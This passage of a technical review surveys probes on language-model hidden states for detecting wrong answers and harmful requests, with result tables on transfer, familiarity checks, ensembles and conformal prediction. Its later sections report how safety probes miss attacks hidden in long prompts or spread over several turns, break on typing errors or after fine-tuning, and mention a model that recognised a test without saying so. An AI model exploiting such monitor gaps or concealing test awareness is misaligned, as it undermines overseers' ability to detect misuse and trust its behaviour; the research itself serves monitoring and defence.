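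The researchers tested short factual questions (TriviaQA and NQ-Open), school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning (GSM8K), and news summaries (CNN/DailyMail). The AUROCs in the table are averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over sampled meanings. The researchers had INSIDE's samples for only some of the summaries.

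| Score | Trained on labels? | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | no | 0.826 | 0.802 | 0.777 | 0.559 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.674 | 0.496 |
| INSIDE | no | 0.712 | 0.789 | 0.615 | 0.578 |
| ActMap | yes | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.721 |

The advantage is largest on summaries, where the other scores are close to chance. One unsupported clause can make a long summary count as wrong, and averaging over hundreds of tokens can easily hide the few in that clause.

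However, ActMap uses hidden states and also learns from labels, while the other scores do neither. In the test by Liang and colleagues, where both kinds of probe learned from labels, hidden states raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by only 0.004 to 0.024. That test used different models and features, but it suggests that a good part of ActMap's 0.05 advantage over token entropy on TriviaQA comes from the labels. The advantage also depended on the amount of labelled data. With about 3,800 labelled answers, a tenth of the TriviaQA training data for Qwen3-8B, ActMap reached 0.815, below the 0.847 of mean token entropy. With a quarter of the data, it reached 0.855.

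Most of the useful information was in the differences between layers. On the same data, the last token's hidden states alone, taken from all layers, gave an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.886 for the full table. Averaging the last layer's hidden states over the answer gave only 0.754. The type of classifier hardly mattered, since a logistic regression reached 0.877. A classifier was useful mainly for the model and task it was trained on, and did little better than chance on answers from another model.

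*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages the hidden states of a model's last five layers for each token, using random weights that add up to 1, and passes the result through the model's output head. It repeats this ten times, averages the ten sets of token probabilities, and computes the entropy of the average. The entropy is low when all five layers favour the same token and usually higher when they favour different ones. A second network, trained partly on labelled errors, turns the sequence of entropies into a score for the whole answer.

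In tests on a model that infers what people want from images and text, the method detected errors with an AUROC of 0.631 on MINA, a collection of social media posts, compared with 0.578 for mean token entropy. On MIND, which covers online shopping, the method's AUROC was 0.548, compared with 0.538 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers. The method's score on MIND is only slightly better than chance.

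It is unclear whether the mixing helped. The ablation study removes parts of the trained network but not the mixing. Removing one of the training objectives lowered the AUROC by 0.038, which is most of the advantage on MINA. Gao and colleagues call the result epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of an averaged prediction also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

### Confidence on misspelled questions

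Hidden states should be most useful when output confidence contains little information. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, study such a case in diffusion language models. Instead of writing from left to right, these models start with a masked answer and fill in the positions over several steps, usually beginning with those where they are most confident. The confidence of an answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities its tokens had when the model filled them in.

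LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, answered mathematics problems from GSM8K with 56% accuracy. When characters in the questions were swapped, accuracy fell to 37%, but average confidence hardly changed, from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of confidence for separating correct from wrong answers fell from 0.666 to 0.575. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of confidence but not its ranking of answers.

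To test whether the hidden states still contained useful information, the researchers averaged them over the answer at one layer and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct. They fitted one version of this readout on misspelled questions alone and another on misspelled and clean questions together. The table gives all results for the same 400 misspelled test questions.

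| Score | Fitted on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | – | 0.575 |
| Hidden states of the answer | misspelled questions | 0.665 |
| Hidden states of the question, before any answer | misspelled and clean questions | 0.647 |
| Hidden states of the answer | misspelled and clean questions | 0.720 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | – | 0.711 |
| Agreement with ten extra answers | – | 0.842 |

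The fairest estimate of the gain from hidden states is the increase from 0.575 to 0.665, which Yadav and colleagues use as their main result. They also fitted ten simpler signals, such as token entropy and answer length, to the same labelled data. All scored below 0.590, so access to labels alone does not explain the improvement. A separate comparison, between the 0.720 and the 0.647 obtained from the question alone, shows that some of the information concerns the answer itself as well as the difficulty of the question.

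The gain varied with the random misspellings. Across four random sets of misspellings, the average improvement on GSM8K was 0.073, but one set produced no gain. All four sets produced gains on a set of science questions. With a new readout fitted for each of eleven benchmarks, the method helped on five but lowered the AUROC on WinoGrande by 0.070.

A probe distinguished misspelled questions from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.997, but the same kind of probe had an AUROC of only 0.533 for finding wrong answers. A simple explanation is that every test question was misspelled, so detecting the misspelling did not help separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Yadav and colleagues instead argue that a score for the question cannot help because it is the same for every answer to that question. This argument does not fit their test, which ranks answers to different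 questions, and the hidden states of the question alone did better than output confidence.

The problem also affects LLaMA-3-8B, which writes from left to right rather than by diffusion. On the misspelled questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.628, and a readout from its hidden states reached 0.721. Sampling is the better choice when more computation is available. One extra answer gave a better ranking than the readout with an AUROC of 0.665, and ten gave a far better one. Combining the readout with one extra answer raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.754, but with three or more extra answers, sampling alone was better than the combination.

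### What a correctness probe measures

A probe can predict correctness without measuring uncertainty in the hidden state. For example, it may learn that the model often gets questions about obscure singers wrong, and give all such questions low scores. Those scores would be useful, but they would not show that the model's own computation was uncertain about a particular singer.

Liang and colleagues distinguish native estimators, which measure uncertainty at the point where they take their data, from surrogate estimators, which use data from one point to estimate uncertainty at another. INSIDE is native because it measures how widely the hidden states vary. A probe that reads hidden states to predict whether an answer's meaning is correct is a surrogate for uncertainty about meanings. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy is also a surrogate, and it saves the computation that sampling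 requires. Of the 41 methods in the survey that read hidden states, 34 are surrogates.

The geometric scores are harder to classify. They measure distances in the space of hidden states, but those distances are to the points where the model would rank another token first. They could therefore count as native, or as another way to express uncertainty about the next token.

The objection matters little to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because a surrogate that finds more errors than a native score is more useful. The distinction between the two matters more when researchers use a probe's success as evidence about the model itself. In the misspelling experiment, a probe could partly predict errors from the question alone, before the model had written anything, which supports the objection.

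Native estimators are hard to check directly, because a hidden state has no true level of uncertainty to compare them with. Researchers usually test them against correctness too. Liang and colleagues leave open whether native estimators for hidden states are necessary. Their clearest case for measuring inside the model is for a different question: whether an answer relied on a supplied document or on what the model learned in training. This requires tracing the updates of individual components, which token probabilities do not reveal.

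Internal measurements can be tested by intervention. If a measurement reflects something the model uses, changing that thing should change the model's behaviour. Yadav and colleagues tested their readout this way by shifting the answer's hidden states in the direction the readout associates with correctness, far enough to raise the readout's log-odds by 1. This lowered the probability of the model's own answer by about 0.16%, whether the answer was right or wrong, and had no clear effect on the probability of the correct answer. When the model generated new answers under the same kind of shift, its accuracy did not change. The model therefore seems to make little use of this direction when choosing an answer, even though the direction predicts correctness.

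## Whether probes stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs

A probe that flags wrong answers or harmful requests is another head on a fixed encoder. It uses the hidden state without checking whether the input is familiar, so it can be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar one. In a broad comparison of correctness probes, those that read hidden states or attention directly did well on new datasets with familiar kinds of questions, but lost most of their advantage over chance on new kinds of questions. Several remedies help with some unfamiliar inputs but fail on others.

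### Confidence far from the training data

A linear probe computes

P(correct) = σ(wᵀf + b)

where f is the vector of features, w and b are learned, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a score into a probability. Suppose the hidden state has two features. In training, correct answers cluster around (2, 1) and wrong answers around (1, 2). A probe with weights (2, −2) and b = 0 gives the two cluster centres scores of 2 and −2, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Its boundary is the line where the two features are equal.

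An unfamiliar input at (6, 1) gets a score of 10 and a probability of 0.99995. This probability is more extreme than that of a typical training example, although no training example was near this input. The score grows with distance from the boundary, whether or not there are data on that side. An input at (50, 49) is much farther from the training data, but in a direction parallel to the boundary, so it gets the same 0.88 as a typical correct answer.

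Standardising the features does not prevent this and can make it worse. If a feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 in training, a change of 1 in that feature becomes a change of 10 after standardisation. With a weight of 0.5, the score then moves by 5.

### Accuracy on new datasets and new kinds of question

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied the parts of a correctness probe separately to find out which ones matter. They compared 19 sets of features from five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Of their seven datasets, three have short-answer questions, two yes/no and two multiple-choice. The table gives AUROCs for linear probes on Qwen-3-8B, tested on datasets they were not trained on.

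| Features | New dataset, same kind of question | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's hidden state at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states averaged over layers and tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Highest token probability, averaged | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Distance from correct training answers | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The lookback ratio measures how each attention head divides its attention between the question and the answer so far. Internal variance consists of three numbers: the entropy of the token probabilities and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers. One of these two measures, circular variance, is computed by scaling each layer's average hidden state to length 1, averaging the scaled vectors across layers, and subtracting the length of the resulting vector from 1. For example, if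 the scaled vectors for two layers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so the circular variance is 0.29.

On new questions from the training dataset, the last hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.82 across all five models, compared with 0.76 for internal variance. Internal variance was worse on familiar kinds of question but much better on new kinds. Srey and colleagues suggest that raw hidden states and attention may encode task-specific patterns, which a probe learns along with more general ones.

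The good result for internal variance is tentative. The other measure of differences between layers, used alone, did better on new kinds of question (0.66) than on familiar data across the five models (0.53). A probe with one input number learns little more than whether high values mean correct or wrong. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. They attribute such apparent improvements to this instability, which may also have helped internal variance. The transfer tests also used only one random seed. On Gemma-3-12B, the order of the other features changed substantially, although hidden states and attention again lost much of their advantage.

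Other changes to the probes did not solve the problem. Using the hidden states of every layer instead of just the last one raised the AUROC on new kinds of questions only from 0.60 to 0.61. Nonlinear probes got better results from weak features on familiar data but generally did worse on new datasets. Labeling more than about 128 to 256 answers helped little, at least on familiar data.

Label quality mattered more. On a set of science questions, correctness labels from a common measure of word overlap matched a person's judgments only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for labels from a language model. Probes trained on the language model's labels were better. Asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before its answer usually made the probe worse, possibly because such sentences add formulaic words with little information about correctness.

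Longer texts gave a similar result. The researchers trained a probe on 256 factual claims from biographies that Qwen-3-8B had written. Its AUROC was 0.78 on that collection but averaged 0.62 on eight others, which covered books, cities, films and other subjects as well as a second set of biographies. Token entropy, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.67 on the first collection and averaged 0.68 on the others. Part of the probe's decline may come from the labels, because the judge that labelled the claims had reference documents only for the first collection.

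*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports a similar pattern for programs. Probes identified correct solutions to programming problems with an AUROC of up to 0.90, and some of this ability transferred to other tasks, but accuracy fell in settings closer to real software projects.

### Longer prompts, typing errors and updated models

An input can cover the same subject as a probe's training data and still be unfamiliar, for example because it is much longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on similar requests hidden in prompts filled with code, often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99%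 of the long ones. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10% and 88%.

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a request takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but about −1 in a prompt of 100,000. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but ordinary tokens have more chances to score highly in a long prompt. One probe of this kind missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts.

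The researchers' preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Trained without any long prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The researchers could design a probe for long prompts because they knew how the inputs would change. The same probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

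*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors can break probes even when the model still mostly interprets the request correctly. An error rotates the hidden state sharply at the misspelled token, and the effect fades over the following tokens. Reading the probe after the user's message reduces the disturbance. By contrast, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) finds that small numerical differences from changing the batch size or arithmetic precision do not harm probes that read the prompt.

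The encoder can also change while the inputs stay the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four kinds of safety probe on two models after 12 kinds of update, without retraining the probes. Storing the weights with fewer bits had little effect, but fine-tuning often made the probes worse. Fragility varied sevenfold among the probes, and those for private information degraded most. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test its probes again.

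Some probes stay reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model mixes up which person or object in a text has which obligation. A probe trained once kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of competing information. The advantage averaged 0.10, and it remained on five of the six models when two changes occurred together. The task stayed the same, so this is consistent with the much smaller losses that Srey and colleagues found on new datasets of a familiar kind.

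### Checking familiarity first

One possible remedy is to measure how far the hidden state is from the probe's training data, for example by Mahalanobis distance, and ignore the probe when the distance is large. In the two-feature example, this would catch the inputs at (6, 1) and (50, 49), but not an unfamiliar input that the model maps to (2, 1).

Measuring how far an input is from familiar ones can also rank inputs backward. Saghir treated ordinary comments as familiar and hateful ones as out-of-distribution, and described each comment by nine features that summarise how a language model's internal representations change across its layers. These features helped a classifier trained on labelled comments tell the two groups apart, but distance from the ordinary comments had an AUROC below chance, meaning it tended to rank hateful comments as more familiar than ordinary ones.

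The reason is that distance depends on a group's spread as well as its centre. For any group of inputs,

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre

with both terms measured in the units of the familiar data. Suppose the ordinary comments have a variance of 1 in each of the nine features, so their average squared distance from their own centre is 9. If the centre of the hateful comments is at a distance of 1 and their variance is 0.7 per feature, their average is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. They look more typical than the ordinary comments, even though their centre is in a different place. In the held-out data, the hateful comments' more distant centre added 0.4 to their average relative to the ordinary comments', and their smaller spread subtracted 2.1.

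To test this explanation, Saghir moved the hateful comments' features away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. The same procedure lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam's larger spread had helped to detect it. Equalising the spread requires knowing which inputs are unfamiliar, so it can explain a failure but not repair a detector in use.

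Text length can make a familiarity check look better than it is. One published score, adapted for use on inputs, separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Matching by length removed 70% of the messages, so the two figures come from different sets of messages, but a developer should still check whether a word count would separate the inputs equally well.

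Rankings were also backward for toxic comments from another source (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435), but none of ten further comparisons showed a clear reversal. Five were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. The labelled classifier did not transfer reliably either. Its AUROC fell from about 0.65 on its training sources to 0.555 on the new source of toxic comments, where the uncertainty range included chance.

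Distance is also better for deciding when to distrust a probe than for replacing it, because in the comparison by Srey and colleagues, distances from correct training answers predicted errors poorly.

### Ensembles, Bayesian probes and anchors

Another approach is to make the probe itself less certain about unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several probes. A Bayesian probe puts a posterior on the weights, as a Bayesian last layer does. If S is the covariance of the weights, a standard approximation for the probability, with b = 0, is

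P(correct) ≈ σ(wᵀf / √(1 + π·fᵀSf/8))

A third option is an anchored probe, which takes as input the hidden state's similarities to a set of anchor examples instead of its coordinates (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, 2026).

The table shows these methods applied to the two-feature example. The ensemble has three probes, with weights (2, −2), (2.2, −1.8) and (1.8, −2.2). The Bayesian probe has independent weights with means of 2 and −2 and standard deviations of 0.2. The anchored probe weights its cosine similarities to the two cluster centres by 10 and −10.

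| Probe | Familiar, (2, 1) | Unfamiliar, (6, 1) | Unfamiliar, (50, 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| Ensemble | 0.87 | 0.9999 | 0.63 |
| Bayesian | 0.87 | 0.9996 | 0.56 |
| Anchored | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

All three methods lower the probability at (50, 49). The ensemble's three probes give scores of 2, 21.8 and −17.8 there, which differ even in sign. But at (6, 1) their scores are similar, at 10, 11.4 and 8.6. The probes were trained on the same data and have similar boundaries, so they extend the same pattern into a region where it may not hold.

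The Bayesian probe does only slightly better at (6, 1). Far from the data, the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so the adjusted score approaches a fixed limit. In the direction of the first feature, this limit is about 16, which still implies near certainty. A posterior with more variance in directions the training data did not cover would reduce this confidence. The anchored probe is less confident because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, however far the hidden state moves.

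Of the three, anchored probes have the clearest results on new data. When researchers trained correctness probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another, the AUROC was 0.753 with anchors and 0.630 without. Anchors also raised the AUROC in every transfer between trivia datasets, by up to 0.13. But they did not help probes that detect unsafe content, whose average AUROC was 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without.

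The evidence on ensembles is less direct. Srey and colleagues included ensembles that average probes trained on different kinds of question or with different features. Their pretrained probes were broadly competitive with untrained scores on longer texts, but neither group was consistently better. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data, instead of averaging. This lowered the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, compared with 0.039 for changing from the simplest design to the best one.

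### Conformal prediction on internal scores

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to any score. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of answers that contains a correct one with at least a chosen probability. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, apply it to a score based partly on a language model's hidden states. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect calibration questions with known answers, and sample several answers to each from the model.
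2. Give every sampled answer a reliability score between 0 and 1. Record 1 minus the highest score among the correct answers, or infinity if none is correct.
3. Set a threshold that most of the recorded values do not exceed.
4. For a new question, return every sampled answer for which 1 minus the score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration questions have recorded values of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the target error rate is 20%. The method adds infinity as a tenth value and takes the eighth smallest, 0.5, as the threshold. If a new question has three possible answers with scores of 0.8, 0.55 and 0.2, the system returns the first two.

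The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. The new question's value is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest eight with a probability of at least 80%. This argument fails if the calibration questions are about history and the new ones are about physics. Correct answers may get lower scores in physics, and the sets will then miss them more than 20% of the time. Reading hidden states does not restore the guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue only that a better score can make the failure smaller.

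Their score gives equal weight to how often the model gave the answer and how much seeing the question raises the answer's probability at each layer. To compute the second part, they pass each layer's hidden state through the model's output head, with and without the question, and take the difference in the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens. If adding the question lowers this average from 3.0 to 2.0 at one layer and raises it from 2.5 to 2.7 at another, the two layers together contribute 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

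One test of the score under a change of subject used multiple-choice questions from one academic discipline for calibration and from another for testing. Averaged over five models, the resulting answer sets missed the correct answer 11.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, an existing method based on outputs. The sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. When both the calibration and test questions were medical, the miss rate improved much less (22.6% instead of 23.2% for one of the models).

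This is good evidence that the combined score ranks answers better when the subject changes. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions themselves, because the method rescales the internal part separately for each question. The sampled answer that gains most from the question gets a value of about 1 and the one that gains least gets 0, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. The internal part can therefore only rank the answers to a question against each other, not show that all of them are unreliable.

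Taken literally, the rescaling formula can also, oddly, score a unanimous answer below one given in only 90% of the samples. When every sample is the same letter, the largest and smallest values are equal and the internal part is 0, so the answer scores 0.5, while the 90% answer can score 0.95.

Sampling also limits how low the target error rate can be. If 15% of the calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, no threshold can bring the error rate much below 15%.

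### Monitors in use

Google already uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and work by Kramár and colleagues informed those probes. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model that also classifies prompts. The combined system accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and otherwise sends the prompt to the language model. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A similar combination cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for every prompt.

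This arrangement helps with unfamiliar prompts only if the probe gives them intermediate scores. In the two-feature example, the input at (6, 1) would never reach the language model, because the probe's score is extreme. A separate familiarity check could also send such prompts to the language model, provided it ranks them as less familiar than ordinary prompts.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) concludes that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

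Some newer tools translate hidden states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

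Unlike an ordinary probe, a natural language autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state from its description, so a user can compare the reconstruction with the original. A poor match could be a sign that the description is unreliable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how reconstruction changes when fine-tuning moves the hidden states away from those of the original model. For Llama, larger movements went with much worse reconstruction (correlation −0.74). The relationship was weak for two Gemma models and absent for Qwen (0.05), so a good reconstruction for Qwen would not show that the hidden state was familiar.
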